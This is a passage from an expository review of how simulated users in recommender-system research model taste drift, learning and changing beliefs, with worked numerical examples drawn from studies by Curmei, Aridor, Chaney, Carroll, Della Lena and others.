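Under any mixture of the three rules, the user's vector stays within a fixed region. Each step moves it part of the way toward an item, the opposite of an item or the user's baseline, so it can never go beyond the furthest of these points or its starting point. Curmei and colleagues use this property to criticise earlier amplification models. They consider the unlimited growth of interest in Jiang and colleagues' model implausible, and they object that in Kalimeris and colleagues' model the system's estimate of a user directly changes her true preferences, which may get the causal relationship wrong.

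The objection about causation is serious, as the slower-learning remedy illustrated, but unlimited growth matters less than it seems to. In Jiang and colleagues' model, an interest of 5 already means a click probability of 99%, so further growth would hardly change anyone's behaviour. Bounded preferences can also be extreme. Curmei and colleagues doubt models whose users end up consuming a single type of content almost all the time, but a user who follows their own mere-exposure rule does the same under a greedy recommender. They cite audits of real platforms that have not found extremes as strong as the theoretical models imply, and this evidence also counts against their own rule, at least when it is combined with a greedy recommender.

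### When engagement and diversity both improve

An operator worried about narrowing might track both engagement and the diversity of what people consume. Curmei and colleagues construct a case in which both measures improve because the recommender is steering the user. They measure engagement by the average rating and diversity by entropy, which is highest when the user consumes all items equally often. If preferences are fixed, softmax selection provably achieves the most entropy possible for its average rating.

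Under mere exposure this is no longer true. Their "persistent" recommender applies softmax only to items that lie in the direction in which its estimate of the user has just moved. In a simulation with two factors, 1,000 items and γ = 0.1, it moves the user's preference in a circle through one region of the catalogue after another. She rates the items highly because they are always close to her current preference, and over a full circle she consumes a great variety. The persistent recommender beats ordinary softmax on both ratings and variety, but it does worse when preferences are fixed.

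Curmei and colleagues call this deliberate steering "arguably" undesirable. Someone could disagree, since the user in the model does enjoy what she gets. Either way, the example shows that a recommender can move people's preferences a long way without either measure showing it. The example also depends on treating the vector as taste. A user with fixed tastes who was only learning about the catalogue could not be led round the same loop for ever, because she would still know on the second lap what she learned on the first.

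### Taste or belief

The evidence on mere exposure can be read in more than one way. Lee (2001) argues in *The Mere Exposure Effect* that people prefer familiar things because they are less uncertain about them. In one of her experiments, prior exposure, a sense of familiarity and confidence each increased liking. This reduction in uncertainty would be a change in belief. The first documentary viewer grows surer with each film. If she avoids things she is unsure of, she would click more often even if her expectation had stayed at 0.

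Fang, Singh and Ahluwalia (2007), in *An Examination of Different Explanations for the Mere Exposure Effect*, put more weight on feeling. Their participants read an article while banner ads for an unfamiliar camera brand rotated above it. Positive reactions to the ad averaged 3.91 on a 9-point scale among those who had not seen it, 4.73 after five exposures and 5.11 after twenty, even though participants could not reliably recognise the ad afterwards. In a second experiment, five exposures raised liking from 4.75 to 5.92. The gain disappeared when the experimenters told participants that background music might be causing certain feelings, or making information easier to take in, and asked them to disregard this effect.

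If a liking vanishes once a person attributes it to the music, it is doubtful that their taste had changed. But the participants may have felt the same as before and only corrected their answers.

These experiments also repeat one stimulus, whereas the documentary viewers watched nine different films. The formula assumes that seeing one film has the same kind of effect on liking for every similar film. Sguerra and colleagues expect that patterns will probably differ between music and short-video platforms, where people return to the same creators or types of content rather than the same clip.

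The form of the rule also doesn't show whether a user's taste is drifting or the user is learning about content. Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024), in *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, use the mere-exposure formula with steps that shrink over time, on the grounds that early experiences affect preferences most. They find that recommenders that explore less can polarise users. One version of their rule has steps of a half, a third, a quarter and so on. The second documentary viewer's taste drifted by these steps, but the first viewer's expectation also moved by them towards a taste that never changed.

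Operant conditioning already involves belief, because surprise requires an expectation. The shoppers could have learned which shop offered free shipping more often, with no change in what they wanted from a shop. Curmei and colleagues acknowledge that the effect concerns behaviour and that applying it to preferences is an additional assumption. Their model also uses the same expectation for every item, so it predicts that a user who has just seen several superb comedies will be disappointed by a decent documentary, even if the documentary is exactly as good as she expected. The model doesn't represent how sure she is of her expectation, and the expectation doesn't affect what she chooses.

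Of the three effects, hedonic adaptation is most plausibly a change in taste, since the experiments ask people how much they are enjoying something while they consume it. *Enhancing the Television-Viewing Experience through Commercial Interruptions* (Nelson, Meyvis and Galak, 2009) reports that viewers' enjoyment of a programme declines as they watch and that commercial breaks can restore it. Viewers do not foresee the decline and would rather avoid the breaks. A model with one vector can represent either the enjoyment or the mistaken forecast, but not both.

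Curmei and colleagues acknowledge a related omission: their model describes how preferences change but not how they form, since its users have preferences even about content they have never seen. It also treats being shown an item and consuming it as the same event, although a viewer learns much less from a thumbnail than from the film. If a modeller sets the first documentary viewer's initial preference to her true taste of 0.8, the simulated viewer will choose documentaries eagerly from the first day. Setting it to 0 gets her early choices right but again leaves drift as the only explanation for the later ones.

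## Models with fixed tastes and changing beliefs

A modeller can avoid this dilemma by giving the simulated viewer two numbers for documentaries instead of one: a fixed taste and an expectation that changes as she watches. In *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, Aridor and colleagues model users this way across a whole catalogue, where trying one item also changes what a user expects of similar ones.

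### How trying one item changes expectations of others

In their model, the value of item n to user i is the sum of two parts:

x(i, n) = v(i, n) + β × v(n)

The first part is idiosyncratic, meaning it belongs to this user alone. The second is how much people in general value the item, and β sets its weight. If β is 0, other people's reactions don't help predict hers, while a large β means everyone values items in much the same way. The simulation draws all these values at the start and never changes them.

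A user's belief about an item she has not tried is a normal distribution. Users start with different means because they come from different backgrounds.

The items are arranged in a ring, and the distance d between two of them is the smallest number of steps from one to the other. The correlation between their values is ρ^d, where ρ lies between 0 and 1. If ρ is 0.5, the correlation is 0.5 for neighbours, 0.25 at two steps and 0.125 at three. Aridor and colleagues give the example of a viewer who watches *John Wick* and learns more about *John Wick: Chapter Two* than about *Titanic*.

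In each period the user picks the untried item with the highest score:

score = μ − ½ × γ × Σ

Here μ is the mean of her belief, Σ is its variance and γ is her risk aversion. Economists call this score the certainty equivalent, the sure payoff she would accept in place of the item. A user with γ = 0 ignores uncertainty. All users are short-sighted and never try an item just to find out whether they like it.

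Consuming an item reveals its value exactly, whereas each documentary in the earlier example gave the viewer only a noisy signal. The value of everything else remains uncertain. After her first item, the user changes the value she expects from an item at distance d by ρ^d times the surprise, which is the value she got from the first item minus the value she expected from it. Her variance for the item at distance d falls from σ² to σ² × (1 − ρ^(2d)). Once she has tried several items, the formula also accounts for the overlap in what she learned from them.

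### The four-item example

Aridor and colleagues illustrate the model with four items, numbered 0 to 3. Items 1 and 3 are next to item 0, and item 2 is opposite it. The user expects a value of 0 from each item, with a variance of 1, and ρ is 0.5. Nothing distinguishes the items yet, so suppose she starts with item 0.

If it turns out to be worth 0.5, she now expects 0.5 × 0.5 = 1/4 from each of the two near items and 0.25 × 0.5 = 1/8 from the far one. Her variance has fallen to 3/4 for each near item and 15/16 for the far one. The near items have a higher expected value and a lower variance, so she picks one of them next, however risk-averse she is.

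If item 0 turns out to be worth −0.5, she expects −1/4 from the near items and −1/8 from the far one, with the same variances as before. She now expects more from the far item but is less sure about it. With γ = 1, the near items score −0.625 and the far item about −0.594, so she moves away. With γ = 2, the scores are −1 and about −1.06, so she stays near an item she disliked. The scores are equal at γ = 4/3, so she stays if her risk aversion exceeds that value. A worse experience raises this threshold, which makes her more willing to leave. If item 0 had been worth −1, the threshold would be 8/3.

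A good experience therefore keeps every user in the neighbourhood, and a bad one can also keep a cautious user there. An operator who saw only the cautious user's second choice might wrongly infer that she likes items in that neighbourhood.

### Narrowing without drift

The full simulation has 200 items, and each user tries 20 of them. Aridor and colleagues ran it for 100 populations of 100 users at every combination of five levels of risk aversion, five standard deviations, six values of ρ and six values of β. Catalogues of 100 and 500 items gave similar results.

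They compared three regimes:

- With no recommendation, users rely on their initial beliefs and their own experience.
- With recommendation, the system knows the common part of every item's value and what each user believes, but not her idiosyncratic tastes. It combines the two to suggest an item, which has the same effect as telling her the common values and letting her update her own beliefs.
- With the "oracle", the system knows the full value of every item to every user and always recommends the best one she has not yet tried.

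They measured narrowing by the distance between each choice and the next. The table gives the results when the values of similar items are correlated.

| Regime | Distance between successive choices | Average enjoyment as ρ rises | Overlap between users' choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendation | Shortest, and shrinking over time | Rises | Lowest |
| Recommendation | In between | Stays about the same | Highest |
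| Oracle | Longest, and growing over time | Stays the same | In between |

Some clustering is good for users, because a person's favourite items tend to be near one another. Even users with the oracle consume more similar items when ρ is above 0. Users without recommendations cluster more, because they find a region they like and stay there, although the ring may contain better regions they don't know about. Higher correlation and higher risk aversion both strengthen this effect. When ρ is 0, one item carries no information about its neighbours, and the distance is flat and equal in all three regimes.

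Users' tastes are fixed in all of these runs, yet their consumption narrows, and it narrows most when there is no recommender. A researcher who treated narrowing as a sign of taste drift would wrongly report drift, and would report the most among users without a recommender.

The oracle also shows how much the judgement of a policy depends on the user model. In the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, a recommender that showed the user her current favourites sped her towards extremes. Here, showing each user the items she truly values most is the ideal, and the other regimes fall short of it. The two recommenders follow nearly the same rule, but clicks change users' interests in the simulation by Jiang and colleagues, while users' tastes are fixed here.

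Recommendation also increases average enjoyment. The gain is smaller when ρ is high, because users then learn more from their own experience and need recommendations less. Diversity of consumption is a poor guide to enjoyment, particularly without recommendation. Among risk-neutral users without recommendations, those who consume a wider range of items tend to enjoy them less, because users who like what they find stay with similar items, while disappointed users try something different. Among highly risk-averse users who get recommendations, the correlation between diversity and enjoyment is positive.

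These benefits depend on an unusual recommender, one that gives users accurate information about items they have not tried and does not aim to increase clicks or viewing time. A system that kept suggesting sequels to films a user had already enjoyed would tell her little she couldn't have guessed, and the model gives no reason to expect it to broaden her choices.

### The MovieLens observations

Aridor and colleagues designed their model to explain a result from the film site MovieLens. In *Exploring the filter bubble* (2014), Tien Nguyen and co-workers followed users over time and measured how similar their films were, using tags describing the films' content. The data covered 17 years, according to Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine.

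Nguyen (2014) explains the method in a blog post. The researchers dropped each user's first 15 ratings, because MovieLens had chosen those films to learn about new users. They also dropped ratings from the next three months, when people might have been rating films they had watched before joining. They divided the remaining ratings into blocks of ten and compared the beginning of each user's history with the end. Users in the "Following Group" took recommendations in at least half of their blocks, and those in the "Ignoring Group" never took any.

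Over time, MovieLens recommended a narrower range of films, and users rated a narrower range. But users who took recommendations narrowed less than users who ignored them, and gave higher ratings. In the simulation, too, users without recommendations narrow most. Nguyen also suggested to Communications of the ACM that people avoid the risk of exploring a new film, which resembles the role of risk aversion in the model.

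The match is weaker evidence for learning than it looks. Aridor and colleagues knew the result when they built the model, so reproducing it shows only that learning could explain it. A drift rule that moves people's tastes towards whatever they choose would also narrow the consumption of users who ignore recommendations. People also decided for themselves whether to follow recommendations. Those who did may have been more adventurous to begin with, and might have narrowed their consumption less on any site.

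In the blog post, Nguyen concludes that narrowing is "just the natural state of developing preferences". The phrase could describe a viewer whose taste is still forming or one who is finding out what she likes, and the ratings are compatible with both.

### When users become more alike

A drawback of recommendation in the simulation by Aridor and colleagues was that users' choices overlapped more than they did with the oracle, because everyone got the same information about the common part of each item's value. This effect grew with β. When β is high, some overlap is desirable because people's favourites coincide, and the choices of users without recommendations overlapped too little.

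Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017), in *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, found another way the same outcome can arise. Their simulated users also have fixed tastes. On average, a user knows 98% of an item's value to her in advance. The recommender has no access to this value.

Users choose from a ranked list. Each user multiplies each item's known value by n^(−0.8), where n is the item's place in the list, and picks the item with the highest result. The item in tenth place counts for only 16% of its known value, so it needs more than six times the known value of the top item to be chosen over it. The 2% of an item's value that users don't know about matters little compared with this discount for position.

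Chaney and colleagues simulated 100 users over 1,000 time intervals, with ten new items in each interval, and averaged the results over ten runs. They compared six recommenders. Four were standard types, each based on popularity, item content, social ties or matrix factorisation (the method of user and item vectors described earlier). The fifth ordered items at random, and the sixth, called "ideal", ranked them by their true value to each user.

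When the standard recommenders trained only once, users became slightly more alike than under ideal recommendations and then returned to the ideal level. When the recommenders kept retraining on choices they had influenced, users became steadily more alike without enjoying their choices more. The users who lost the most enjoyment tended to be those whose choices had converged most with their nearest neighbour's. Chaney and colleagues suggest that people with unusual tastes may suffer most, because a model with few factors describes them badly.

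Winecoff and colleagues found that the results of this simulation depend on how the researcher pairs users. The original study also includes a comparison with randomly paired users, which avoids this problem. In that comparison too, every recommender except the random one made users more alike than ideal, and the popularity recommender had the largest effect.

In Chaney and colleagues' model, users don't learn from experience. The share of an item's value that a user knows stays constant, and trying one film has no effect on what she expects of another. Her choices change only because the recommender reorders the list. Changes in the list are therefore a third possible explanation for a change in someone's choices, alongside taste drift and learning, and an analyst has to allow for them before attributing the change to the user.

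Whether recommendation widens an individual's choices is less settled. In *Filter Bubble or Homogenization?*, Anwar, Schoenebeck and Dhillon (2024) object that earlier work treats narrow individual consumption and similarity between users as two ends of one scale. They separately measure inter-user diversity, which is how much users' average genres differ, and intra-user diversity, which is how widely a typical user ranges around her own average.

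Users in this model have a fixed favourite genre and receive noisy signals about each item's quality and genre. The recommender adds another signal, such as how many people have already consumed the item. Recommendations based on past consumption drew users towards the same blockbusters, which reduced diversity between users but barely changed the diversity of what each user consumed. In the model, then, recommendation weakens filter bubbles mainly by making users more alike, with little increase in how much each one explores.

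The disagreement with Aridor and colleagues may come partly from how each model assumes users learn. In Anwar and colleagues' simulation, a user's signal about one item doesn't depend on what she has consumed before, so she can't settle into a region of items merely because she knows it. Users therefore narrow their own consumption less, which leaves less narrowing for a recommender to undo. Anwar and colleagues also found that recommending the most-consumed items within each genre, instead of overall, made individual users' consumption more varied.

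Recent field evidence suggests that better recommenders steer viewers less towards blockbusters. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analyse an experiment on about 8.5 million Netflix subscribers over 60 days in 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received each improvement as Netflix released it. The improvements increased total viewing and moved it from the most popular titles towards moderately popular ones, with little effect on the most obscure. They argue that this happens because a weak system falls back on popular titles when it lacks data, while a better one needs less data to find a good match.

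The wider spread of viewing across titles is evidence against treating homogenisation as a fixed property of recommenders. However, it doesn't directly show that any two subscribers have less in common. The experiment also compares a good recommender with a slightly better one, so it can't show what would happen without a recommender.

### When the recommender controls what the user learns

Even when people's tastes are fixed, a recommender can have a lasting influence on what they choose, because it affects what they find out. Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin (2026), in *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried it?*, model a user who estimates her tastes by linear regression on her own past experience. Each thing she consumes is a bundle of goods or attributes, and she has to work out which part she enjoyed from how much she enjoyed the whole.

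Suppose a viewer underrates documentary content by 0.2 and overrates violence by 0.2. If the system shows her only films that contain the two in equal amounts, her errors cancel. On average, she enjoys the films as much as she expected, so neither estimate tends to improve. A film with slightly more documentary content than violence would please her a little more than she expected, but she might credit both attributes and overrate violence even more.

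Della Lena and colleagues show that the consumer learns her tastes fastest when she meets each attribute on its own, equally often. Her estimates converge on her true tastes only if her experiences keep providing information in every direction. A provider would have to know both her tastes and her mistakes to stop her learning entirely, but needs only her consumption history to slow it. The most effective way to slow it is to keep offering the combinations of attributes that already dominate that history, much as a recommender biased towards popular items would. The first documentary viewer's expectation, and with it her revealed interest, could then stay well below her taste of 0.8 for a long time.

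Other researchers have asked how a system built to help such a user can learn her tastes while she is still learning them herself. In *Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users*, Yao, Li and colleagues (2021) model a system that suggests one type of item at a time. The user accepts or rejects each suggestion, and only she finds out how good an accepted item was. She keeps a confidence interval for the value of each type and rejects a suggestion only if some other type's interval lies entirely above the suggested type's interval. Her early acceptances reveal little about her tastes, because she accepts anything she is still unsure about.

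Suppose the system must identify her best type with an error probability of at most δ. The number of suggestions it needs grows in proportion to 1/δ, compared with log(1/δ) if it could observe her enjoyment directly. Reducing the permitted error from 1% to 0.1% therefore requires 10 times as many suggestions, compared with only 1.5 times as many if it could observe her enjoyment.

The same group extended the idea to large catalogues in *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022). The system offers two items and sees only which one the user takes. She has a fixed taste vector that she doesn't know, and her estimate of an item becomes more accurate as she consumes more items like it. Both she and the system can stay wrong about the best item. She turns it down because she underrates it, so she never finds out that she was wrong, and the system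 records another rejection.

Their algorithm first checks whether her answer to a given comparison would be reliable. If it wouldn't, the algorithm shows her items from the directions she has explored least. It draws conclusions from her choices only when she has enough experience. After a set number of rounds, it recommends the item it estimates is best for her.

Yao and colleagues measure performance by regret, the total enjoyment lost compared with always recommending the best item. Their upper limit on regret over T rounds grows roughly as T^(½ + s), where s is close to 0 for a user who learns efficiently and approaches ½ for one whose estimates barely converge. Running the system 100 times longer multiplies the limit by 10 when s is 0 and by about 32 when s is ¼. If s were ½, the limit would be multiplied by 100, so the limit on average loss per round would not fall. The result requires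 a large and varied catalogue.

### What a fixed taste rules out

The exploration phase of this algorithm helps only if tastes are fixed. If they are, showing someone unfamiliar items teaches her about them. If exposure also changed her taste, as in the mere-exposure models, the system would be altering the taste it was trying to measure. The guarantee would no longer apply, because it compares her enjoyment with what she would get from the best item for her original taste.

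A similar problem affects any attempt to detect amplification with these models. The second documentary viewer's taste changed, but an analyst who fits a fixed-taste model to her clicks will conclude that her taste was 0.8 all along and that she was gradually discovering it. If the viewer also reports enjoying documentaries more than she used to, the analyst will credit the recommender with finding her better ones.

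Aridor and colleagues suggest that preferences may be stable, which is a fair warning against assuming that changes in behaviour reflect changes in taste. But their simulation can't show that real preferences are stable, because it holds them constant. The measured change in taste would be zero even if the recommender in their model showed the same few items for ever to get clicks.

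## Models that update beliefs and tastes separately

A simulated user can have both a taste that changes with exposure and expectations that change with experience. She chooses items based on her expectations, and her taste determines how much she enjoys them.

### A viewer with two changing states

If documentaries are the only content that matters, such a user needs four rules:

- Choice: she clicks with a probability equal to the logistic function of 4 × expectation.
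- Enjoyment: what she feels while watching is taste + random noise.
- Belief: new expectation = expectation + K × (enjoyment − expectation).
- Taste: new taste = taste + g × (1 − taste).

K, the weight she gives to the latest film, equals her variance divided by the sum of her variance and the noise variance. If both variances start at 1, K is a half for the first film, a third for the second and a quarter for the third, as it was for the first documentary viewer. The number g, from the mere-exposure rule, sets how far each documentary pulls her taste towards 1. With g at 0, the model describes someone like the first viewer, whose taste never moves. If instead she always knows her current taste exactly, it describes someone like the second. For a cautious user, the choice rule can subtract a penalty for uncertainty, as in the model by Aridor and colleagues.

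Suppose a third viewer likes documentaries moderately, with a taste of 0.4, but initially expects 0. Each documentary moves her taste a tenth of the way towards 1 without her knowing. On average, her taste and expectation change as follows.

| Documentaries watched | Taste | Expectation | Click probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.46 | 0.20 | 69% |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.34 | 80% |
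| 9 | 0.77 | 0.53 | 89% |

Her expectation rises by 0.53. It would have risen by 0.36 even if her taste had stayed at 0.4, so about two thirds of the increase comes from learning about the taste she started with. The remaining 0.17 comes from drift. Her taste has risen by 0.37, so less than half of the drift has reached her expectation, and therefore her clicks. Her expectation lags behind her taste because she gives every past film equal weight, including films she watched when she liked documentaries less.

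She would catch up faster if she knew that her taste could change. If she allows for a random change with a variance of 0.1 between films, K levels off at about 0.27. For the viewer in the table, K falls to 0.1 by the ninth film and keeps falling. How quickly a user learns therefore depends partly on how stable she thinks her taste is.

Belief also affects drift, because her taste changes only when she watches something. If she had started with an expectation of −0.5, she would have clicked on 12% of the documentaries offered instead of 50%, and her taste would at first have changed about a quarter as fast. Even with g fixed, two users with the same taste but different beliefs can therefore drift at different speeds under the same recommender.

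Different observations help estimate a viewer's beliefs and her tastes. Her choices depend on what she expects to enjoy, as do her predictions of how much she will like a film. Ratings and other reports of enjoyment during or after a film depend on her taste, although they are noisy and she may mark a film down because it disappointed her. Viewing time reflects both expectation and enjoyment, since she starts a film based on what she expects, but her decision to keep watching after half an hour also depends on how much she is enjoying it.

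### When expectations change tastes

In this model, expectation affects taste only by determining how often she watches. Carroll and colleagues built a simulated user whose expectations change her taste directly. They adapted it from an economics paper, *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021), which proposes that people adopt worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. A person considering a new worldview judges its consequences partly by her current worldview and partly by the new one. A trait called mindset flexibility determines how much weight each worldview gets.

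The theory can produce extreme views without repeated exposure. In a case with two possible actions and a worldview anywhere between 0 and 1, Bernheim and colleagues prove that the best new worldview is always 0 or 1, depending on whether the current worldview is below or above a threshold.

Carroll and colleagues apply the idea to a user who chooses her next preferences at every step:

1. The recommender shows her a slate, which the simulation represents as a mix of content types in certain proportions.
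2. She picks an item. The probability of each type is proportional to its share of the slate multiplied by e^(β × engagement), where engagement is the inner product of her preferences and the item.
3. She forms an expectation of future slates by cubing each type's share of the current slate and rescaling the results to add up to 1. Cubing exaggerates whatever is already common, to represent people's tendency to overweight what comes easily to mind.
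4. She chooses her next preferences at random, with higher probabilities for those that have a higher value.

The value of a possible new set of preferences is

λ × (engagement judged by her current preferences) + (1 − λ) × (engagement judged by the new ones)

with λ = 0.9. Carroll and colleagues describe λ as how open the user is to change, but in their formula a higher λ gives more weight to her current preferences. The formula also needs to refer to the items she would pick if she had the new preferences, as it does in the original theory. If the items came from the expected slate regardless of what she liked, the first term would be the same for every candidate and would have no effect on her choice.

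Suppose a user can like either comedies or documentaries, and currently likes comedies. Engagement is 1 for an item of the type she likes and 0 for the other type, and β is 1.

| Documentaries in the slate | Documentaries she expects | Value of still liking comedies | Value of switching to documentaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| 60% | 77% | 0.45 | 0.18 |
| 80% | 98% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

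When four fifths of the slate are documentaries, she expects almost no comedies in future, and switching becomes the better option even though her current preferences carry nine tenths of the weight. Her next preferences depend on her current ones and on the slate, not on what she picks from it, so she can switch without watching a documentary. In the drift models that respond to the user's choices, by contrast, a slate she ignored would leave her preferences unchanged.

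In Carroll and colleagues' simulation, preferences and items are directions on a circle, spaced 10 degrees apart. They made users choose less randomly when their preferences lay near either of two points on the circle. A user who chooses less randomly gets more of what she likes, so preferences near those points are better for her, and a recommender can get more engagement from her there. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that they designed the simulation so that a system trained on long-run engagement would gain from shifting users' preferences, and their system did shift them.

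In this model, the user's beliefs are about what the recommender will offer. She always knows her own preferences and how much she would enjoy an item, so she does not learn in the way the first documentary viewer does. The model is therefore not a version of the two-state user above, but it does show that separate states need not be independent. If a platform truthfully announced that it would soon carry far fewer comedies, these simulated users would update their beliefs and also start to lose their taste for comedy.

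Carroll and colleagues expect real people's preferences to depend on other beliefs too, including beliefs about the world. Someone who learns from a documentary how farms treat animals may enjoy cookery programmes less. The researchers warn that capturing such effects might require far more, and more varied, data than their experiments used.

### Finding out what one likes

Two designs from 2026 model a user who doesn't fully know her own preferences, and both represent that uncertainty in more detail than a single expected value can.

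*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) simulates a shopper who talks to an AI agent before buying. Her target, the one item in the catalogue she really wants, stays the same throughout. Her preference state is the set of features on which she has formed a preference so far. In the film version, she starts with preferences on an average of fewer than two of the about 88 features that apply to her target.

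The agent can add to this set in three ways. For some features, such as price, a question is enough. For others, she has to see examples before she knows what she prefers. For a third group, she needs an explanation. A new hiker, for example, can't say how deep her boot tread should be until someone explains how tread depth affects the ground she can walk on safely. These groups correspond to economists' search, experience and credence features, the first two of which come from Nelson's work on experience goods. Saracay and colleagues use "experience" more loosely, since their simulated user can find out that she likes slow-burning films by seeing one in a list of options, without watching it.

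They tested the idea on 25 people who imagined shopping for a sweater. For each of ten features, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Every participant asked for help with at least one feature. Afterwards, they could state a preference in 85% of cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. People differed in which features they needed help with, so a modeller can't assume that everyone needs help with the same ones.

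The study counted any written preference as a success, so it shows that people had more to say after getting help, but not that they would have enjoyed the sweater they described. It also doesn't show whether the examples revealed a preference or created one. Saracay and colleagues write of users "constructing" preferences, but the target item in their model is fixed, so the simulated shopper is discovering a preference she already had.

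The benchmark built on this model shows how far choices can depart from a fixed taste. An agent talks with a shopper for up to five turns, then recommends five items, and succeeds only if she picks her target item. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94.3% of the time when it had a full list of the shopper's preferences, but 27.6% of the time when the shopper had to learn them. In that harder setting, none of the five language models tested exceeded 56% in any product category. Some shoppers didn't recognise the right item when it was recommended, because the agent had described it badly or they still knew too little about what they wanted. A purchase log would record these mistakes as ordinary choices.

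This shopper may not know all her preferences, but once a feature enters her set, she knows its correct value and never forgets it. The consumer in the regression model by Della Lena and colleagues can be mistaken about her preferences. After each experience, she changes her estimate for every good in proportion to the surprise, and the size of each change also depends on which goods she has previously had together.

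One of their examples has four goods, which can be labelled A to D. The consumer has tried each one alone, and then A with B, B with C, and C with D. Now she tries A alone again and enjoys it by 1 more than she expected. According to their formula, her estimates change as follows:

| Good | Change in estimate |
|---|---|
| A | +0.38 |
| B | −0.15 |
| C | +0.06 |
| D | −0.03 |

Her estimate for B falls because she now gives A more of the credit for the time she had both. She then gives C more of the credit for the time she had B and C, and her later estimates shift in turn. Anyone watching her choices would see her lose interest in B, although she has had no new experience of B and her taste hasn't changed. Della Lena and colleagues point out that such shifts often count as signs that people construct their preferences as they go along, but here they come from rational learning.

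The model also limits how fast a consumer can learn. With n goods or attributes, noise of variance σ² and t experiences, her total expected squared error is at least σ²n²/t. She reaches this minimum by trying each good or attribute alone, equally often. If the number of attributes doubles, she needs four times as many experiences to reach the same total error.

A provider that can slow a user's learning can also speed it up, again without knowing her tastes or mistakes. It can offer combinations that differ most from the patterns in her history, so that she can separate the effects of things she has always had together. Della Lena and colleagues cite Microsoft's bundling of Internet Explorer with Windows in the late 1990s as an example of slowing learning. In the model's terms, many people then had little experience of rival browsers from which to learn whether they preferred them.

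Neither design lets taste change. Della Lena and colleagues could add drift by letting the consumer's true preferences change between experiences, but her regression would then treat old experiences as evidence about her current taste, as the third documentary viewer's average does.

### Simulated users built on language models

Simulators built on language models can hold a much richer description of a person. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a roadmap for AI agents that make recommendations, suggests comparing these simulators on four points: how closely they match real behaviour, how well a researcher can control them, what they output besides clicks, and whether their actions reflect those of real users. Control includes setting how much a simulated user's preferences drift, which is easier if the program keeps the relevant quantities as explicit numbers.

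Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PsyBer-Agent*, do this with three numbers between 0 and 1:

- Cognitive reserve rises when an item is new to the user or clashes with her profile. It falls when the item is complex or resembles what she has just seen.
- Emotional satisfaction moves 35% of the way towards a target after each item. The target is the average of three scores: the item's fit with her profile, that fit multiplied by the item's novelty, and its popularity.
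- Self-congruence moves by the same fraction towards its own target. This target is higher when the item fits her profile, and lower when the item suits her recent habits better than her long-term preferences.

For example, if an item has a fit of 0.8 and scores 0.5 for both novelty and popularity, the satisfaction target is 0.57. If a user's satisfaction was 0.30, it rises to 0.39.

These states can represent a user getting tired or bored, but not her tastes or how much she expects to enjoy something. Her profile comes from data recorded before the simulation and, by default, stays fixed during it. So she can't develop a taste for documentaries or discover that she already had one.

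In *Do Generative Recommenders Deepen the Information Cocoon?*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) let a simulated user's profile change. A language model first uses each user's purchase history to write a profile of her interests, habits and motives. In each cycle, the simulated user sees five products and picks one based on her profile and her last five choices. Every five cycles, the language model reviews her whole history and rewrites the profile, keeping the original as an anchor.

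The rewritten profile combines the simulated user's tastes and beliefs in one text. If it describes her as newly keen on board games, a reader can't tell whether her taste changed or she just discovered an interest she already had. The simulation also gives her little to learn from, because it records what she picked and why but not whether she enjoyed it. She has to pick one of five products even if none suits her, and the simulation then uses that choice to write her next profile.

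Yang and colleagues used these agents to compare two traditional recommenders with two generative ones. The traditional recommenders score each item separately, while the generative ones represent each item as a short sequence of codes and produce recommendations one code at a time. The researchers ran the simulations for 15 cycles and retrained each recommender after every cycle. The simulations had about 5,000 users of office products and 19,000 users of toys and games.

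The range of product categories shown to each user narrowed in most runs, but generally more slowly with the generative recommenders. For office products, the final overlap between different users' recommendations, where 1 means identical lists, was 0.22 and 0.14 for the two traditional recommenders and 0.11 and 0.06 for the two generative ones. All four recommenders increasingly concentrated on a small set of popular items. The generative ones also used a narrower range of item codes. In one of them, the variety of first codes, which determine the broad kind of item, fell by 54%, while the variety of last codes fell by only 13%.

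These results describe what the recommenders showed, not what the users came to like. The comparisons vary the recommender, the item codes and the model size but keep the same rules for the simulated users, so they don't show how much of the narrowing depends on the rewritten profiles. Chaney and colleagues found that repeated retraining makes users more alike even when their tastes are fixed. Yang and colleagues ran each configuration once and did not calibrate the agents against real behaviour. They present the results as a comparison of recommenders rather than an estimate of how much narrowing happens in practice.

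### When one trait affects another

A language model given separate descriptions of taste and belief might still mix them. *A Behavioral Trait Leaks into Preferences* tested this for two other traits in the simulators Agent4Rec and SimUSER, whose prompts describe what a user likes and, separately, how active she is. Activity should affect only how long she browses.

The experimenters changed the description of low-activity users to high activity but left their preferences the same. Recommendations came in pages of four items, and each page suited the user less than the one before. Given the same pages, the more active versions accepted items further from their stated tastes. With films, the average satisfaction score in Agent4Rec rose from 3.18 to 7.44. When only one item in ten suited the user, the score still rose from 3.06 to 6.51. Changing how much users conformed to other people's ratings,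 or how varied their interests were, affected satisfaction in Agent4Rec far less.

Among real MovieLens users, more active people tend to give lower ratings. This compares different people, so it doesn't show what would happen if one person browsed for longer, but it also doesn't support the idea that active users are easier to please. A researcher using these simulators to compare two recommenders could mistake a difference in user activity for a difference in the recommenders' quality.

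The proposed remedy gives each simulated user a standard based on her own history. The program labels every page as above, near or below that standard, and the user leaves after two poor pages in a row, however active she is. This reduced the leak, partly because a fixed rule, rather than the language model, now determines when the user leaves.

The same kind of test would suit a simulator with separate tastes and beliefs. Raising how much a user expects to like documentaries, without changing her taste, should change how often she chooses them. If it also makes her enjoy the same documentary more, the researcher should check whether the designer intended that. Some people may well enjoy a film more when they expect to like it, but a simulator should include this effect only as a deliberate choice.

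### What the simulators have been compared with

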